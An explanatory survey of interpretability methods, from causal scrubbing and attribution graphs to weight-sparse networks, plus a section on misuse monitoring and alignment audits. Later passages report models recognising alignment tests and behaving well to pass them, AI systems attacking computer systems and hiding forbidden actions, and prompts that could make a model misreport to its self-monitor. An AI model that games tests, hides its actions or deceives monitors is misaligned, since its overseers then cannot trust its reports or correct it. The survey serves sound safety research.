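Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a whole description at once. If the description is right, swapping any activations that are equivalent under it should not harm the network's performance. Unlike an interchange intervention, where a variable is changed and a new answer is expected, causal scrubbing keeps every variable the same, so the answer should not change.

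Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. We think component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activations between these two inputs should not change the network's outputs. Replacing C's activation with one from any other input should not change them either.

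The full procedure makes as many of these swaps as the description allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a random reference input. The scrubbed network will have to give the right answer for it.
2. Start at the output and look at each component that feeds into it.
3. If the description gives that component a variable, calculate the variable's value on the reference input. Pick another input at random with the same value, and use it as the new reference for that component.
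4. If the description treats the component as irrelevant, take its activation from a random input.
5. Repeat for everything that feeds into the components with variables, back to the start of the network. Then run the network forward on this mixture and measure its loss.

Because the replacements are real activations from other inputs, a swap removes only the connection between the activation and the current input.

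Their example is a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones as we read from right to left. The researchers thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked the first condition and head 2.1 checked the second.

For example, suppose the reference input is the balanced string "(())". The string "())(" passes the counting test, so the activations of heads 1.0 and 2.0 can come from it. The string "))()" passes the right-to-left test, so the activation of head 2.1 can come from that one. Both replacement strings are unbalanced, but if the description is right, the network should still output "balanced".

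The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the labels are in random order. The description above scored 88%. Plots of the heads' outputs suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also reject strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, and adding this detail raised the score to 93%. The researchers then added claims about how the heads get their information from earlier layers, and the score fell to 72%. A more specific description permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail.

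Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Giving every string the same 26% chance of being balanced, the true proportion, would produce a lower loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network does better on accuracy, with 82% against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The description therefore captures something real, but the scrubbed network often assigns high probability to the wrong answer.

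The results for induction heads are more worrying because researchers use that label often. In a two-layer network, the usual account of how these heads continue repeated text recovered only 35% of performance. A revised account recovered 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing information to travel by more routes, and treating three earlier heads separately.

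Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, "John is the subject" and "John is the repeated name" allow exactly the same swaps. The test can also give a description a better score for leaving out the negative name movers, because it then scrambles their activations as irrelevant, which removes some of the opposition to the right answer.

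One member of the Redwood Research team later said the work had mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. The researcher thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. Another researcher replied that people had used the method on small networks with reasonable success, and the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well.

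### Searching the weights for a variable

Sometimes a researcher can guess one step of a procedure but not the rest. Circuit probing, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looks for the part of a network that computes a single hypothesised variable:

1. Choose a variable and one attention or MLP block, and freeze the network's weights.
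2. Train a mask that switches off neurons in the block. The goal is for the remaining neurons to give similar outputs when the variable has the same value and different outputs when it doesn't. A penalty keeps the number of neurons small.
3. Save one output for each value of the variable, and classify new inputs by which saved output is nearest.
4. Remove the selected neurons from the full network and see whether its performance falls.

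An ordinary probe adds a classifier to the network, while circuit probing mostly takes parts away. Lepori and colleagues tried it on a one-layer transformer that calculates $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could use the identity

$$a^2-b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$$

For $a=5$ and $b=3$, the first procedure adds 25 and −9, and the second multiplies 8 by 2. Both give 16. In the attention block, circuit probing found neurons that computed $a^2$ and $-b^2$ but none that computed $a+b$ or $a-b$. Removing the neurons it found confirmed that the network used them.

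Ordinary probes, both linear and nonlinear, gave the same result here. In a second experiment, the network had to do two tasks that both used $a$ modulo 29. The first task also used $b$ modulo 31, and the second used $c$ modulo 23. During each task, a nonlinear probe could decode the variable that only the other task needed, but circuit probing and linear probing found little sign of it.

Removing the neurons for the shared variable ruined both tasks, while removing those for $b$ ruined the first task and left some of the second intact. Erasing the same variables with LEACE didn't reveal this division.

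Like the masks used to search for circuits, circuit probing can sometimes create what it is supposed to find. A good control is to search for a variable that the task doesn't need, as in the second experiment. The removal test also assumes that the selected neurons do nothing else, which Lepori and colleagues consider unlikely to be completely true.

### Circuits of learned features

A single head or neuron often has several unrelated functions, so no short label describes it. Sparse feature circuits, a method from 2024, instead use the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes. The method uses concept-finding to get the nodes and procedure-finding to get the connections between them.

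1. Train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream. Each one rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part that the features miss.

2. Treat every feature and every error as a node. Estimate each node's effect on the logit difference, or another metric, from gradients, and keep the nodes whose effect is above a threshold.
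3. Estimate how much of each node's effect passes through each later node, and keep the strong edges.
4. Ablate everything else to test faithfulness. Label each remaining feature by reading examples of text on which it is active.

Because the errors are nodes too, the network behaves normally until the researcher removes something. If a circuit works only with its error nodes in place, the features don't account for the behaviour.

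The resulting circuit can still be too large for anyone to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that sparse feature circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. An edge between two features is also hard to interpret when an MLP block lies between them, because a gradient describes the block's response only near one input.

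### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with the MLP problem by replacing the blocks. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

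$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and active features.

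The researchers build a graph for a single prompt as follows:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** Putting the transcoder in place of the blocks gives a "replacement model".
2. **Fill in the errors.** On the chosen prompt, add an error node wherever the prediction differs from the real MLP output. Copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and keep them fixed. The result now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
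3. **Calculate the edges.** With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and weight $w_{s\to t}$ into feature $t$, the edge between them is $a_s w_{s\to t}$. A feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and the contributions add up to the target's total input.
4. **Prune.** Take the sizes of the edges and rescale them so that those into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

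$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

5. **Group and label.** Read examples of text on which each feature is active, and combine features that play the same role into "supernodes". People do this by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough.
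6. **Intervene.** Suppress or strengthen a supernode in the original model, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

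This is close to an interchange intervention on the variable "which state", and it is much better evidence of a two-step procedure than the graph alone. When the replacement wasn't a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

### How much the graphs capture

The replacement model only roughly reproduces the original model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer test model. When it replaced all the MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which the test model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so agreement on easier text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared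 with 11.5% for the test model.

Error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so adding them makes the output match perfectly whether or not the graph is right. In one extreme case, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Interventions are a better check. Across pairs of features in the test model, the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the effect on the second of removing the first. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and in the copy with fixed attention. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps need separate testing.

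Some of the intervention results agree with the graph by construction. A feature can write to many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Within that range, only the direct effects in the graph can occur. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

They say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, even on the quarter or so of prompts where the graphs gave them satisfying insight. Readable graphs also leave a lot out. Ameisen and colleagues pruned a graph for one acronym to several sizes and measured completeness, a score that falls as more of the important nodes' input comes from errors or pruned nodes. Completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

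The largest gap is that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. On the Mary and John sentence, a graph of this kind would miss the central step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues found that step with a slower method.

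The graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. If this suppression explains an answer, the suppressed features are important but inactive, so they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Cross-layer features can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it describes the wrong procedure if the original model works through the chain.

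### Extensions and alternatives

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the attention gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these interactions to the graph. For "Aunt Sally", one would look for a pair of features, one at the current "Aunt" and one at "Sally" that marks it as following "Aunt". Gao and colleagues regard this as progress but point out that it rarely gives simple attention circuits, because the computation is spread across many heads.

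Other researchers can now test the method on popular models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of these models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

The interpretability company Goodfire breaks down a language model's weights instead of its activations. Its method learns small subcomponents of the weights, only a few of which should matter on any one input. During training, an adversary removes whichever of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents would do the most damage, and the model's behaviour has to stay the same. This requirement is stricter than copying activations, since a transcoder can match an MLP block's output while computing it differently.

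The parts of any learned decomposition may belong to the model, or they may be products of the training method that found them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) make this point about decomposing weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They prefer to study networks whose original weights are simple enough to interpret.

### Networks with few connections

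Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code, using small transformers in the style of GPT-2. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. A node is one neuron or one number that a component reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. They trained a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss below a target, and replaced each removed node's value with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

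One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron has a positive value on either kind of opening mark. Another has a positive value on a double mark and a negative value on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the end.

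The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 edges in all, so nearly a quarter of their connections belong to this circuit.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. If this description is right, the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the network treat a flat list as nested.

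Both predictions held when Gao and colleagues tested them on the full network. Long lists also misled ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers predicted errors on new inputs from a description of the procedure, which is much stronger evidence for that description than reproducing the right answers.

The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is already less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217.

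These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change into the ordinary one, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

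Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one description of a weight can hold for all text, not just for one task. They removed a weight, found the places where this changed the network's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, these places were mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

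$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}$$

where CE is the prediction loss with the weight intact ($\mathrm{CE}_0$), removed everywhere ($\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$), or kept only where the rule applies ($\mathrm{CE}_f$). A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75. Keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must recover at most 0.25, and the rule may apply to no more than half of the text.

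The table shows the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that scored reliably well across ten new samples.

| Network | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
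| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparsity clearly helps, and the two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. But even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed the strictest test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Agents that explain circuits

Describing components takes so much work that researchers have begun giving the task to AI agents. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of a known circuit's components and 20 example prompts. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, wrote new prompts, and ran experiments with attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. It used these tools about 14 times per component before writing a description. Claude then grouped the components by function.

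The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, and GPT-5 judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a "one-shot" system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

An agent that matches the published answer may have memorized it rather than discovered it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed all the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads, duplicate token heads and previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Its only errors in these five classes were two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the answer.

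It was easy to miss that Claude already knew the answer. During the experiments, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, it usually didn't use the published names for the heads, and its descriptions were imperfect. On other tasks, where it showed no sign of remembering the paper, it could sometimes guess a plausible procedure from the prompts alone.

To find out whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

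$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy on the Mary and John circuit hardly changed at lower values of $\alpha$ but fell substantially above 0.7. The drop shows that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone, because noise wouldn't have affected a remembered answer. The steady accuracy at lower values could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it found the real pattern despite the noise.

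Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what the heads write. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes in output. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-shot system's averaged −0.08, and random groups averaged −0.28.

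This score measures only the grouping, so an agent could put the name movers together and still describe them wrongly. An agent that had memorised the published groups would also score well. Researchers could avoid this by training new networks to contain a chosen circuit, as Gupta and colleagues did, and keeping the answers private until the agent has finished.

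## Which purposes a probe serves and which need a circuit

Tracing and describing a circuit takes far more work than fitting a probe, and many uses of interpretability don't need it. Sharkey and colleagues list uses such as monitoring a model, changing it, predicting its behaviour, improving it and extracting what it has learned. A company can use a probe to catch requests for malware without knowing how its model recognises them. But if the model itself has attacked somebody's server, the company will want to know why, which it can't learn from a probe's score.

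### Monitoring a running model

A monitor has to correctly classify the inputs it receives in deployment. If a direction in the activations separates requests for malware from all other inputs, a probe can flag those requests even if the model doesn't use that direction.

Probes also take little compute to run. An activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. The model itself does about 8 billion per token, roughly one per parameter, so the probe adds about one part in two million to the compute.

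The main alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the conversation and judges it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic runs on its own models. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the attention keys and values for the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

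On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Because harmful conversations are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% can make most of a monitor's alarms false. Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations is harmful. In a million conversations, a monitor with these error rates would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. A probe with the same error rates would have the same problem, but it could still be useful as a first filter, passing about 1% of the traffic to a slower and more accurate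 classifier.

Self-assessment is more informative than a probe and doesn't need new labels for each kind of harm. But it relies on the model's report, and a prompt that gets a model to help an attacker might also get it to report that the conversation is harmless. Monitoring the activations doesn't depend on that report. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this kind of monitoring to become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

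The greatest risk with a probe is that its inputs will change. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts failed on new datasets, and real attackers change their wording on purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better, because people can read the features. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that hope was mostly wrong. A team that deploys a probe therefore needs to keep testing it on recent traffic.

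Sparse autoencoders may still help a team decide what to monitor. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes starting from transcripts of worrying behaviour, looking for features active in them, and using those features as probes on other transcripts. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

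One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before passing them to the autoencoder. The researchers tried this on Qwen-2.5 7B with a turn in which the assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 (the right answer is 88). The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten candidates (74% accuracy, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often identify exact words.

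A feature for wrong answers would make a useful monitor, but one example can't show that this feature detects the mistake. It might instead respond to a type of puzzle that models usually get wrong.

### Explaining a failure

Knowing the procedure should help most when a model does something strange and nobody knows why. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied a small case of this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm.

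The model could be finding the right answer and deliberately giving the other one, or the threat of harm could be interfering with its search for the answer. The difference matters for safety because only the first involves strategic withholding. Goel and colleagues traced the attention heads that normally pick out the right option and found that harm-detection features on the key side interact with a refusal feature on the query side, which lowers attention to that option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

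This supports the interference explanation. So does the 48.1% accuracy, which is close to chance, whereas a model that always withheld the answer would score near zero. A probe for the right answer could have shown whether the model still represented it, but not why the heads failed to select it. The fix is weaker evidence that tracing was necessary, because subtracting the average difference between activations with and without the harmful sentence might also have restored accuracy. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

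A simple method was enough in a more important case. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not have to trace how the model recognises a test. Neel Nanda cites this work as an influence in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the team's change of direction. According to the talk's summary, simple steering did better than more complex methods.

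The 8% is an estimate from an altered model, and the steering only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The steering vector also doesn't show which details of a test let the model recognize it as a test. Someone designing more realistic tests would need to identify those details, but changing the prompt one detail at a time might reveal them without access to the activations.

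Investigators often don't know which concept to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. It trains both copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so.

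Nothing in the training directly requires the descriptions to be true or readable. The reconstructing model is very powerful, so, as with a powerful probe, a description may contain information that the audited model never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that could read the descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is good evidence that the descriptions give researchers useful leads to test with interventions.

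### Predicting, editing and designing

The easiest way to find out what a model will do on a particular input is to run it. Knowing the model's procedure becomes valuable when there are too many possible inputs to try. The best example is the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues used to correctly predict new errors, though they found it in a network they had trained to have very few connections.

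A researcher who used the hand-traced Mary and John circuit to predict GPT-2 small's failures would have missed most of them.

Editing one behaviour should also be easier with a circuit, because the researcher can see which parts other behaviours share. Lepori and colleagues showed this in a one-layer transformer, where removing selected neurons separated two tasks better than erasing directions with LEACE did. But in larger models, Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders worked poorly for unlearning (removing selected knowledge from a model).

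Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might eventually let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) instead of discovering them one by one. Blocking them all would require knowing every route by which a prompt can get a harmful answer, which goes far beyond suppressing one refusal feature on 129 questions.

A rough account of a procedure can still help people design better networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, a family of networks that process text without standard attention. From induction heads, designers learned that a language model needs to be able to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. A probe for a concept in the text would not have identified that operation. The discovery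 was useful even though the usual description of induction heads did poorly in Redwood Research's tests, because the designers didn't need to explain everything these heads do.

### How complete an account to aim for

A more general reason people want full reverse engineering is that models behave in unexpected ways outside their training data, and a probe can only be used to test for a problem that somebody has already named. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites an early statement of the field's aims, which expressed the hope that reverse engineering would explain safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models nobody has built yet.

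To do this, researchers might have to explain almost all of a model. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic measures an explanation by how much of a model's improvement over simple word statistics it accounts for. By his rough calculation, losing 2% of that improvement would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that covers 90% might therefore account only for grammar and common facts, and miss the abilities that make the stronger model dangerous.

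His opponent replies that the important differences between two models may come from a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. He also suspects that models contain so many interacting heuristics that nobody will reach 99%, but he thinks explaining an important part can still be useful. He is pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features, which he thinks would require something like 99.9%. The two agree more than it first appears, since a partial explanation can help someone find a problem without showing that there are no others.

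Google DeepMind's team changed its research direction in 2025, largely because complete explanations still seemed far from achievable. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. It learned little from this about whether the features were useful.

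The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing. The team doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

One commenter objected to the reasoning behind the change, arguing that scientific breakthroughs usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a fair warning against abandoning basic research everywhere, but it does little to help a team decide whether its current method is working. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, considered the outcome entirely foreseeable.

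Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

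Another reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models when they did. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it no longer studies only individual mechanisms.

At almost the same time, researchers at Goodfire became more optimistic about the original programme. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to give up on single neurons, which seemed to do many unrelated jobs. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and about 90% of these cases had one main job. If this is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

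In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the model's neurons, and a judge given a description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a removed neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

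These are impressive results for a model of that size, but random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. The 73% comes from a harder test and is well short of what the sceptic asks for. Describing each neuron also doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Tigges and colleagues begin to recover the procedure by tracing what drives a neuron and what uses its output, but a behaviour may involve thousands of neurons and the attention heads between them.

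### What each method costs

Most of the work in building a probe is labelling the examples, since fitting the probe is quick. Researchers have fitted probes to models as large as Gemma 3 27B, and Anthropic has used steering vectors on models as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Llama-3.1 8B, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to about 8,000 examples, so a probe trained on a small dataset needs particularly careful testing on new examples.

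Finding a circuit requires matched pairs of original and counterfactual inputs. These are easy to generate for sentences about Mary and John, but they would be very hard to write for an agent that attacks a server after hundreds of steps, because changing one early word may change everything that follows. Once the pairs exist, edge attribution patching takes little compute, whereas ACDC needs thousands of passes per behaviour even in GPT-2 small.

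The time people spend finding circuits is harder to reduce. Each circuit took Gao and colleagues about a day, even in networks they had trained to be easy to read. Attribution graphs require a large transcoder and hours of labelling, and most of Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave no satisfying insight. Researchers have scored edges in open models of about 8 billion parameters. Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but describing neurons is less work than tracing a complete behaviour.

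These costs favour starting with a probe or steering vector and tracing a circuit only when the simpler method leaves an important question open.

| Purpose | Where to start | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a known kind of content or state | A probe, or a model that judges the conversation | Low error rates on recent traffic, including reworded prompts and deliberate attacks |
| Suppress a known state during a test | Steering along a probe's direction | The expected change in behaviour, a much smaller one from random directions, and little damage to other abilities |
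| Explain a particular failure | Text descriptions or features for leads, then patching | An intervention that removes the failure, and experiments that rule out other explanations |
| Edit one behaviour | Steering, then a circuit if other behaviours suffer | The change holds on new inputs, and related behaviours stay the same |
| Predict behaviour on untried kinds of input | A circuit with a described procedure | Correct predictions made in advance, including predictions of errors |
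| Rule out any hidden dangerous behaviour | No current method is sufficient | A nearly complete account of the model |
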